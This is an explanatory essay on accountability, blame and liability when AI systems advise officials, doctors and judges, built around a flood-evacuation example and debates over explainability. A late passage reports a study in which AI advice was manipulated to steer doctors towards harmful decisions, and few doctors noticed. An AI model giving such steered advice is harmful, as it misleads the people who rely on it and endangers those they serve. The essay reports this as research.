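# Accountability for AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions: explanation, blame and liability

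## What it means to answer for a decision that an AI advised

Some AI systems recommend a course of action to a doctor, an official or a military commander, who then formally decides. Accountability for AI recommendations concerns what that person must be able to explain about the decision and who must answer if it goes wrong. Research on it comes from political science, moral philosophy, law and experiments on how people use advice.

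Suppose an AI advisor recommends at two in the afternoon that a flood official evacuate a town of eight thousand people. The river gauge at the bridge shows a normal level and no rain has fallen since morning, so the official can see no reason to move anyone. But if the advisor is right, the roads out will be under water by evening, and she has about an hour to decide. Evacuation is also risky, because hospital patients have to travel and residents who leave for nothing may ignore the next warning. The official is the decision-maker, the company that built the advisor is its developer, and the flood authority that put it into use is its deployer.

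### Answering to a forum

A person who follows or rejects an AI's recommendation may later have to explain why. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, whether or not anyone imposes them, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Those consequences could be a fine, a prosecution or having to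 explain oneself in front of television cameras.

Publishing the advisor's recommendations, or even its code, would make nobody accountable, since openness alone does not oblige anyone to face a particular forum. Under the definition, the official has to explain her own conduct. She could tell an inquiry why she followed the advisor, or why she did not, without knowing how it combined rainfall and river levels. Whether that would satisfy the inquiry depends on the standard it applies. *LAAF* (2026), which adapts Bovens's account to applications that run on language models, lists standards among the necessary conditions for an accountability relationship. An inquiry cannot judge her conduct without a view on whether officials should check the gauges themselves or defer to a system with a good record.

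She is unlikely to be the only actor. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) extends the obligation to developers and users, each of whom has to justify their own part. The AI advisor cannot answer in their place, because in Kun's account in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), the forum questions a responsible party about the AI system. Kun adds that a forum can often get detailed information only if the party under scrutiny cooperates. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that the people who suffered the harm (after a flood, the townspeople) or their representatives deserve a place in the forum.

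### Four senses of "responsible"

If people drown, "Who was responsible?" can mean four different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the most general kind. An actor or event has it if it was a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The storm could pass that test, and so could the official's decision to leave the town where it was and the developer's decision to build an advisor that didn't show the grounds for its advice. Passing the test does not imply fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who stumbles because of a fly in her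 eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths just as surely as a scientist who drops the tube in order to kill, but only the second scientist deserves blame for them.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a post. The official has a duty to decide on evacuations, and the developer has a duty to test the advisor before release. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. They add that people should be able to perform their duties in practice, which is doubtful for a driver whom designers expect to take over an automated car instantly. A rule that the official must verify every recommendation herself would raise the same doubt if verification takes a day and she has an hour.

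A person who is morally responsible for an outcome is a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Responsibility requires that the person caused the outcome, could practically have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would happen. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the care people owe one another. An official who cannot see why an AI advisor recommends evacuating a town may fail the foresight condition. If everyone else involved also fails a condition, the result is what some philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

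Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and its conditions differ from those of blame. In common-law countries, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Organisations can be liable as well as individuals, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself.

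The sources disagree a little about how duty and blame connect. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that moral responsibility always accompanies a role, in the sense that someone who neglects a duty is open to disapproval. Porter and colleagues warn that identifying who had the duty does not settle who is to blame, because the conditions of control and knowledge must also hold. Their caution fits the flood case better. The official's signature on the order shows that the decision was hers, but not that she had the time or information to make it well. A person in her position can easily become a moral crumple zone, the human operator who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.

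### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the decision-maker can follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and overriding right advice is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each occurred when 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The experimenters chose the cases so that the AI's advice was right in exactly three-quarters of them. The percentages below are shares of all decisions by the 60 participants who saw only the recommendation.

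| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance: 50.8% | Under-reliance: 24.2% |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: 14.1% | Correct override: 10.9% |

These participants rejected about a third of the good advice and accepted more than half of the bad. They decided correctly about 62% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Decisions about used cars are very different from decisions about floods, and the experimenters excluded professional dealers and appraisers, so the results are weak evidence of how trained officials would behave. They do show that the same group of people can rely on a system both too much and too little.

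People may follow wrong advice because a machine gave it, a tendency called automation bias, or reject right advice for the same reason, which is called algorithm aversion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, so these tendencies are not quite the same as trust and distrust. The flood official, for example, might distrust the advisor and evacuate anyway because she has no time to find out more. The evidence is also narrow, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

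Researchers differ in how they define over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the person must first have judged correctly and then abandoned that judgement for the AI's wrong advice. If the official rightly thinks the town is safe and the advisor talks her out of it, both definitions apply. If she had no opinion and followed bad advice, only the looser one applies. A reported rate of over-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it is based on.

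A deeper problem with judging by outcomes at all is that a reasonable decision can look like a mistake. If an AI puts the chance of a deadly flood at 30%, the official evacuates the area, and the river stays within its banks, the outcome makes the decision look like over-reliance on the AI, though few people would call it a bad decision. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that the researchers Fok and Weld propose asking instead whether one could have expected the AI to do better than the person on that decision. Zhang accepts the criticism but keeps the outcome measure because experimenters often have no clear way to apply the alternative. An inquiry into a single flood has the same problem because it has only one case to examine.

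### What an explanation can contain

Here, an explanation is any account of why the system recommended what it did. There are several distinct kinds, and a system that supplies one may supply none of the others.

| Kind of explanation | What the flood official might see | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Reservoir level counted most, the town gauge hardly at all | Forecasters and other specialists who check the system |
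| What would have changed the answer | With the reservoir a metre lower, no evacuation | The decision-maker and the person affected |
| Which evidence the system used, and how old it is | Reservoir reading from 06:10, radar image from 13:50 | The decision-maker and the later investigator |
| How confident the system is | A 70% chance of flooding by eight o'clock | The decision-maker |
| A written rationale | A paragraph arguing that the reservoir will overflow | The decision-maker and the person affected, if it is accurate |

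The technical names for the first two rows are feature attribution, which *XABPs* (2025) defines as assigning credit or blame to the inputs, and counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change of input that would alter the result. A provenance record lists the sources, their dates and the steps taken. Confidence is an estimate of how likely the advice is to be correct, and a system can report it without disclosing any of the grounds for the advice. A written rationale is prose that a language model produces alongside its recommendation, as GPT-5.1 did for the used cars. It is the easiest kind to read, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the recommendation.

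*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, names three audiences: staff who use the system's output, people affected by the decision, and auditors or other outside reviewers. Their needs can differ even within one system. In the fraud-detection case that *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes, analysts want to know which features of a payment triggered the alert so that they can override the system quickly and accurately, while regulators want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct a particular decision.

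Some decision-makers do not want a ranking of inputs. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which deals with weather and climate models, forecasters are likely to use such rankings to test whether a model's behaviour is physically plausible, but decision-makers and affected communities are unlikely to engage with attribution maps at all. Expertise probably explains the difference. A fraud analyst handles the same features every day. A flood official may not know how much weight a reservoir reading should carry, but she can see that the reading is eight hours old and telephone the dam.

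A resident who had to leave home, or whose relative drowned, has different questions. *GFGE* (2026) observes that an affected person may want to know why an outcome occurred or what could change it. The ICO guidance links such reasons to the ability to challenge a decision, and adds that people need to know whom to contact for a human review. An investigator needs a record of what happened that afternoon, and evidence of how the developer and deployer tested and governed the system. Nobody can reliably create that record afterwards, so the deployer has to decide to keep it before anything goes wrong.

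### From scoring tools to agents

Much of the thinking about explanation developed around scoring tools, which take a fixed set of inputs, such as rainfall and river levels, and return a number. *From Features to Actions* (2026) represents such a tool as y = f(x), where x is the input, y the output and f a fixed rule. An explanation therefore connects one input to one output.

An AI agent, by contrast, gathers evidence and uses tools over many steps before it recommends or acts. *From Features to Actions* represents this work as a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it then observes. Success or failure then depends on the whole sequence. In the flood case, an agent might search for the reservoir's latest bulletin, retrieve yesterday's by mistake, run a flood model on the old figure and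 recommend evacuation. Every step after the search could be sound. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this spread of early errors through later steps among the main risks of such systems. A ranking of inputs at the final step would correctly show that the reservoir level mattered most, but not that the agent had retrieved the wrong bulletin. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) reports that, for reasons like this, researchers have called for explanations that cover the agent's tool use and execution history.

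The official's position also changes when an agent chooses the evidence. With a scoring tool, she knows in advance what data it uses. An agent decides which gauges to query and when to stop looking, and may never retrieve the most important fact. It may also draft the situation report that the police, the hospital and the bus company use to make their plans. If she then checks the recommendation against that report, she is comparing two pieces of the agent's own work. Agreement from the police adds little, because they have read the same report. She still formally makes the decision, but she bases it on the agent's account of the river.

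### The two disputes

One dispute is about whether anyone may act on a recommendation that nobody can explain. One side holds that people whose lives depend on a decision are owed reasons, and that an official who has none should not order them to evacuate. The other side holds that the system's good record in comparable cases is itself a reason, and that the town could flood while the official waits for a better one. Both sides can accept Bovens's definition, but they disagree about what the official must be able to tell the forum.

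The other dispute is about who should answer for the decision when it goes wrong. The official had the authority to make it, the developer built the advisor, and the deployer gave her the advisor and set the conditions under which she had to use it. Those who deserve blame may not be those who are legally liable. Blame also depends partly on the first dispute, because the less the official could have known about the grounds for the recommendation, the harder it is to blame her for misjudging it, and the more those who gave her a system she could not question have to answer for.

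## Must a recommendation be explained before anyone acts on it?

An advisor with a good record has recommended that the flood official order an evacuation, but she has not been told why. Philosophers have argued about cases like hers mostly with examples from medicine and criminal justice. Some of their arguments are about outcomes, such as whether fewer people die when decision-makers insist on explanations. Others are about what an institution owes the people it makes decisions about, whatever the outcome. Proof that unexplained advice saves lives would answer someone who wants explanations in order to prevent deaths, but not someone who thinks a government owes people reasons when it orders them out of their homes.

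### A good record as a reason

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Medicine often lacks a sound theory of why a treatment works, so doctors rely on trials that show that it does. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge AI in the same way. Trusting a plausible theory without testing it has sometimes hurt patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes London's warning that putting explanation before accuracy can harm patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed".

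On this view, the official should compare how often the advisor has been right about floods like this one with how often officials have been right without it. If the advisor does better, she should act on its recommendation. London would confine each system to only those tasks on which testing has shown that it works, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

That condition is hard to meet for rare disasters. Suppose the advisor has been right about all twenty comparable floods on record. A system that errs 14% of the time would still get all twenty right about once in twenty tries, so the record cannot rule out an error rate that high. A system that reads X-rays, by contrast, can build up a record over tens of thousands of images. London's argument is therefore stronger for routine, high-volume work than for rare floods.

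Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. Durán and Jongsma call their version for algorithms computational reliabilism. Reliability in their sense depends on how experts specified, coded and maintained the system, as well as on its test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well on a test, but it would fail their standard because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality.

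Durán and Jongsma also doubt that an explanation would give the official what she wants. Explanations of a complex algorithm often come from a second program, which produces a simplified picture of the algorithm, such as a decision tree or a heatmap. The official cannot see whether this picture is correct, so she needs a reason to trust the second program. A third program that explained the second would raise the same problem. Testing avoids this regress because it compares the advice with what happened.

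However, they write that a system's reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting on its recommendation, and that the doctor still has to consider what is desirable for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) welcome that limit, though they still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms. The limit makes a large difference in the flood case. The advisor's record may justify the official in believing that the town will flood, but whether she should evacuate it also depends on the state of the roads, the condition of the hospital's patients and whether people could shelter upstairs.

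### Whether people explain themselves any better

A common reply to demands for explanation is that people don't meet them either. Zerilli and colleagues make this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They criticize a British House of Lords committee for declaring it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. They argue that no judge could pass that test. Judges can be swayed by publicity without noticing it, and they may settle on a fair outcome and then search the precedents for a justification. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, though nobody can inspect how the judge formed it.

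Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to an explanation, but think the explanation should be the kind people give each other. Someone who stays home on a Saturday might explain that she is saving for a house, and nobody expects her to describe her brain activity. An AI system could likewise report which factors counted most, or what would have changed the result. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

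Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the reasoning as two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if it is, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Both premises are open to doubt. If doctors and judges are opaque too, that could be a reason to demand more of them. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations justify holding algorithms to a higher standard than people.

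The first premise doesn't distinguish how people reached a decision from what they knew when they made it. The evidence that Zerilli and colleagues collect is mostly about people's motives and how they weigh factors, which people do report badly. They are much better at reporting which facts they had. If a hydrologist had recommended the evacuation, the official could ask him whether he knew that the bridge was closed, and his answer would be useful even if he had no insight into his own motives. Some AI advisors can also answer such a question in words, but that doesn't mean their answers are true.

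Buijsman also defends human reason-giving, despite its imperfections, because other people can judge whether someone's stated reasons are good even if those reasons did not produce the decision. He suspects that people would not bother to explain themselves when the stakes are high unless it improved their joint decisions. This is plausible, but he offers no direct test of it.

The public does seem to apply a double standard. In experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The team attributes this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide, according to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society. The experiments predate the current generation of AI systems, and familiarity may have changed attitudes since. They also don't show how much accuracy people would give up for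 an explanation. A resident might want to know why the authority is moving her and still prefer the more accurate advisor.

### Why accuracy may not improve decisions

Buijsman's main argument starts from his opponents' assumption that outcomes are what matter. A person usually decides what to do with an AI system's recommendation, so the system's accuracy alone does not show how good the decisions will be. He cites an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI's advice was right 86% of the time. Participants without the advice were right 55.5% of the time, and those with it were right 53.9% of the time, because those who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

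Better advice can even make decisions worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time and effort. Both experiments used systems that are now old, but their findings about people may still hold, since a more accurate system could give users even less reason to stay alert.

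Buijsman argues that explanations could make advice easier to check and help people correct mistakes afterwards. Someone who contests a decision may accept the facts and object only to the reasoning, which she can't do without knowing what the reasoning was. Developers have a similar difficulty repairing a system when they don't know why it made an error. The cause was easy to guess when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, because the two have a similar colour and shape, but many errors have less obvious causes.

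Buijsman himself raises the obvious objection that, in most experiments, explanations made little or no difference to people's decisions. He replies that participants who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do, so the explanations had not made the system understandable. If so, the experiments show little about the effects of real understanding. He may be right, but his claim then becomes a prediction about explanations that mostly do not exist yet. He does cite a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task made the advice easier to check and reduced over-reliance.

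He also concedes that if people using an opaque system still decide better than people using a less accurate but explainable process, there is no outcome-based argument against the opaque system. London could accept that test, as long as the trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the system. They would still disagree, mainly about how often opaque systems would pass.

### Models that people can read

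The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees with Durán and Jongsma that a second program cannot make an opaque one trustworthy, but she draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build interpretable models in the first place. The form of these models is restricted so that people can follow how they reach a result, as with a short list of if-then rules. Such a model serves as its own explanation, which is faithful because there is no second program that could misrepresent the model.

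Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 items of information. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. Requiring more information also creates more chances for error. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

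An explanation of such a tool can mislead even if it matches the tool's output. Criminal record and age are correlated with race in the American data, so a second program could reproduce most of a tool's predictions with rules that mention race, even if the tool never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook this kind of explanation for the tool's actual method when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. A judge who read the explanation would learn something about the pattern of predictions but would be misled about how the tool produced them.

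*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that approximate explanations can still improve doctors' working understanding of a system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. These benefits are compatible with Rudin's criticism, since an approximate explanation can help someone who knows that it is approximate. The danger is greater for someone like the flood official, who has only an hour and cannot tell which tenth of an explanation is wrong.

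London's argument would count against interpretable models if they were less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful categories. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed faults in the data. Buijsman likewise reports that several studies found no clear trade-off.

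But Rudin's evidence comes largely from prediction problems of this kind, and she was writing before AI agents that read documents and choose their own sources. A short list of rules could perhaps turn rainfall and reservoir levels into a flood warning, but it could not read the dam operator's latest bulletin and notice that the figures are yesterday's. Her argument still implies that the flood authority should find out how much worse the best interpretable system would be before it gives officials one that nobody can interpret.

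### What institutions owe the people affected

Unlike the arguments so far, the one in *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) would still hold even if unexplained advice reliably led to better decisions. Vredenburgh begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. Her modern example is Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs after a complex, proprietary model rated their performance. Bax asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure that nobody could explain to them.

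Vredenburgh thinks that such people have lost the ability to look after their own interests, an ability she calls informed self-advocacy. It involves influencing the rules, planning their behaviour around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. She argues that people's interest in self-advocacy is especially important in institutions that they cannot avoid and that have power over them, such as courts and welfare offices. This interest supports a right to explanations if they are necessary to protect it and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

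Vredenburgh's right to explanation would require institutions to state the general rules behind their decisions and the reasons for those rules, and to tell people what they could do to get a different result. It would not require an account of everything that happened inside an algorithm. She discusses an Australian welfare system that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year and then demanded repayment of benefits, often mistakenly when people had seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing how the system had processed their particular case. For people who can't use an explanation without help, Vredenburgh proposes free experts, like the caseworkers who help people deal with welfare offices.

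Others doubt that there is such a right. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that it does not exist in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. Taylor argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023) that the reasons given for the right require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh could reply that the rules and their justification come mainly from the institution, so nobody has to extract them from a machine.

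That reply works for the Australian system, which applied a simple formula, but less well for a neural network with no short list of rules. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model of such a network and checking that their results match. Rudin criticises this practice because the simpler model can match the network's results while using different factors. Vredenburgh recognises that a misleading explanation may create an illusion of understanding. Where the stakes are high and a decision imposes harms or withholds entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to comply with the rules.

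Her argument applies to the evacuation only in part. The residents cannot avoid the flood by complying with a rule, so they have little use for advice on how to get a different result that afternoon. They do have an interest in influencing the evacuation policy beforehand and questioning the authority afterwards. The official can act before she has an explanation without harming either interest, provided that the authority has published its policy and keeps the records an inquiry would need. Denial of parole by an algorithm is different, because waiting a week for a proper explanation is unlikely to cause any deaths, and the prisoner could use the reasons to contest the decision or prepare for the next hearing.

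### Optimal for what, and on what information?

Supporters of unexplained advice sometimes describe the choice as one between an optimal decision and an understandable one. The word "optimal" leaves out a good deal. An advisor that chooses the best action can be written as

a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) · V(a, s).

Here x is the information the advisor has, s is a way the afternoon might turn out, and P(s | x) is the probability of that outcome given the information. V(a, s) is the value of taking action a if s happens. The recommended action, a*, is the one with the highest expected value. Changing V or x can change a* even if the calculation is correct, so someone who sees neither V nor x cannot tell whether a* is optimal for her situation or for a different one.

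London discusses a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved them. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but a doctor who used it to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. London uses the case to argue that people should use a system only for the question on which they have tested it. That is a good rule, but the doctor can follow it only if somebody tells her what the question was.

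Rudin points out that the COMPAS risk score did not take account of the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not have known this. A judge who thinks the score already includes it will leave it out of her own assessment, so nobody considers it. If she knows it is missing, she can add it, but with an opaque score she has to guess how much difference it should make.

Now suppose a road crew closed the bridge out of the flood official's town at one o'clock and phoned to tell her. An hour later the advisor recommends evacuation, and she cannot tell whether its data include the closure. She could instead move residents to upper floors. The advisor puts the chance of a flood at 70%, and she expects 40 deaths if it comes while people are sheltering there, so sheltering would lead to 28 deaths on average. These figures and those below are invented.

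| What the official does | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|
| Keeps residents in town, on upper floors | 28 |
| Evacuates, and the advisor took the closure into account | 10 |
| Evacuates, and the advisor assumed the bridge was open | 44 |

If the advisor took the closure into account and still recommended evacuation, there is probably another safe way out. If it did not, its advice is not evidence of another route, and the flood may catch a long queue of cars on the valley road. Let q be the probability that the advisor took the closure into account. The expected number of deaths from evacuation is 10q + 44(1 − q), which is lower than 28 only if q is above about 0.47. An official is therefore right to reject the recommendation if she thinks there is more than about a 53% chance that the advisor missed the closure, even if she trusts its flood forecast completely.

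At q = 0.5 the choice is nearly even, with 27 expected deaths if she evacuates and 28 if she does not. If she could find out whether the advisor had the information, she would evacuate when it did and keep people in town when it did not, and expected deaths would fall to 19. Learning this one fact about the advisor's inputs would save eight lives on average, and she would not need to know how the advisor weighs rainfall against reservoir levels.

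The closure also weakens the argument from the advisor's record. If the bridge was open in all twenty earlier floods, the record shows little about what the advisor does when the bridge is closed. Durán and Jongsma's theory can explain this, because a process may be reliable in some conditions and unreliable in others. But the official can use this distinction only if she knows which conditions the record covers.

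Rejecting the advice would be unreasonable if the official had no such information. The normal reading on the town gauge is a poor reason to stay, because the gauge would read the same at two o'clock whether or not water was on its way from the reservoir. Her unease at being given no explanation is not evidence about the river either. The bridge would also not justify refusal if she knew that it was on the highway authority's list of closures and that the advisor checks that list every few minutes. In that case q would be close to 1.

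Her decision should depend on whether she knows something relevant that the advisor probably doesn't. If she is unsure, she should make a quick check if she can, such as calling the company's duty engineer. She cannot avoid the choice by waiting for a full explanation, because waiting leaves eight thousand people in the path of a possible flood.

### Advice that leaves the reasons to people

Buijsman's own solution is to change what the AI system is used for. He thinks institutions should explain their decisions, and that they can do so while using a system nobody can explain. Explaining a decision becomes difficult mainly when the system's output is nearly the same as the final decision, because the person deciding can then only agree or disagree with it.

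He describes an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors run the tests and base the diagnosis on the results, which they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a woman had further tests if either found something suspicious. A health insurer let an AI system approve claims but not reject them. Employees assessed the remaining claims without seeing any AI advice, so anyone whose claim was rejected could get reasons from a person.

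An advisor of this kind might recommend that the flood official telephone the dam. If the operator confirms that the reservoir is about to overflow, she can order the evacuation and explain it without mentioning the AI. This would satisfy London, because she uses the accurate system. It would also meet much of Vredenburgh's demand, because the residents get a reason they can examine. Similarly, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

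However, this solution works only if people can make the check in time, and the dam's telephone line may be down. It also gives the AI system influence over which evidence people see. A doctor who orders only the suggested tests may explain her diagnosis well but never learn about the test that would have contradicted it. Buijsman acknowledges part of this problem when he assumes that doctors will remain skilled at choosing tests.

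### The facts on which the two views depend

Much of the disagreement about outcomes comes down to questions that researchers could answer for a particular system and a particular job.

| Factual question | Answer that favours acting without an explanation | Answer that favours requiring one |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the best interpretable alternative? | Much less accurate | About as accurate |
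| What does the system's record cover? | Many similar cases, with people using the system | Few similar cases, or the system alone |
| How often do decision-makers know something important that the system does not? | Rarely, or they cannot tell when | Often, and they can tell when |
| Do explanations help people to separate good advice from bad in the time available? | No | Yes |
| Do the explanations report what produced the advice? | Often not | Usually |

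The answer may differ between a hospital that reads thousands of scans a week and a flood authority that faces one emergency in ten years, and so may the most useful kind of explanation. A ranking of the inputs might not help a flood official at all, but a list of the roads the system treated as open might help a great deal.

The argument about what institutions owe people depends less on such evidence, but Vredenburgh's version assumes that people can use the explanations they receive, with expert help if necessary, and that institutions can provide true ones without too great a burden. If either assumption is false for some system, an institution could give explanations that leave people no better able to defend their interests. It would then have to either use the system without meeting its obligation or not use it for that decision.

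## Who ought to answer for an error

Suppose the flood official follows the advisor's recommendation and people die because the advice was wrong. She gave the order, but other people built the advisor, bought it and supplied its data. One view is that she must answer for the deaths because she made the decision. Another is that whoever had control over the error and knew of the risk should be responsible, which may mean the developer and the deployer. Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain errors.

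### The case for holding the decision-maker responsible

Only the official has the authority to order eight thousand people out of their homes. The residents can question her in public and press for her dismissal, but they can't do the same to a software company's engineers. If she could defend herself by blaming the advisor, the company would in effect govern the town without answering to its residents.

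Professionals have a further reason to accept responsibility. A patient relies on a doctor's judgement, and a doctor who passes on whatever a program recommends has not exercised any. Doctors can still use the program, as they use laboratory tests that they could not carry out themselves, but they have to decide whether a result makes sense for the patient. A speaker on a panel that Medical Economics covered said that doctors who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and called for rules that make developers disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

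A clear owner may also make mistakes less likely. If four organisations share responsibility for an evacuation, each may assume that another has checked the route. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found some support for this in 2000, when they gave students simulated flight tasks and a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors with the aid than students who did not. But these students could check the aid against other instruments. The flood official cannot notice an error if nothing in front of her reveals it, even if she knows she could face an inquiry.

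This view is therefore more convincing about who must explain the decision than about who deserves blame for it. An official who gives an inquiry good reasons for what she checked and what she did not has answered for her decision, and may deserve no blame.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Someone in the official's position risks becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, compares the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a person who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

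One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission named the operators' actions as the main factor that made the accident serious. It also criticised their training, their written procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

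Her aviation case is Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. News coverage concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish doesn't deny that they made some, but she points out that automation had left pilots little practice at this kind of flying and then returned control to them when conditions were worst.

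In both cases, control had moved to designers and managers, but the operators were still held responsible. People who think responsibility should match control and knowledge would move more of it to the designers and managers. The flood advisor's developer decided what the official would see on the screen, and the flood authority decided how she would train and how many other jobs she would have during a flood. Both had months to think about these choices, whereas the official had an hour to make hers.

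Some evidence suggests that people in her position cannot be relied on to catch errors. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 doctors worked through written intensive-care cases with AI advice attached. The doctors made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the experimenters steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time otherwise. Only two of the doctors detected the manipulation. The study has not been peer reviewed, and advice designed to mislead may be harder to spot than an ordinary mistake. But people can miss even obvious dangers. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

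In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that most assume an ability to oversee that people do not have. He thinks these policies also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency, or the company that sold it an unreliable algorithm, can answer criticism by saying that an official makes the final decision, without having to show that the algorithm was good enough to use.

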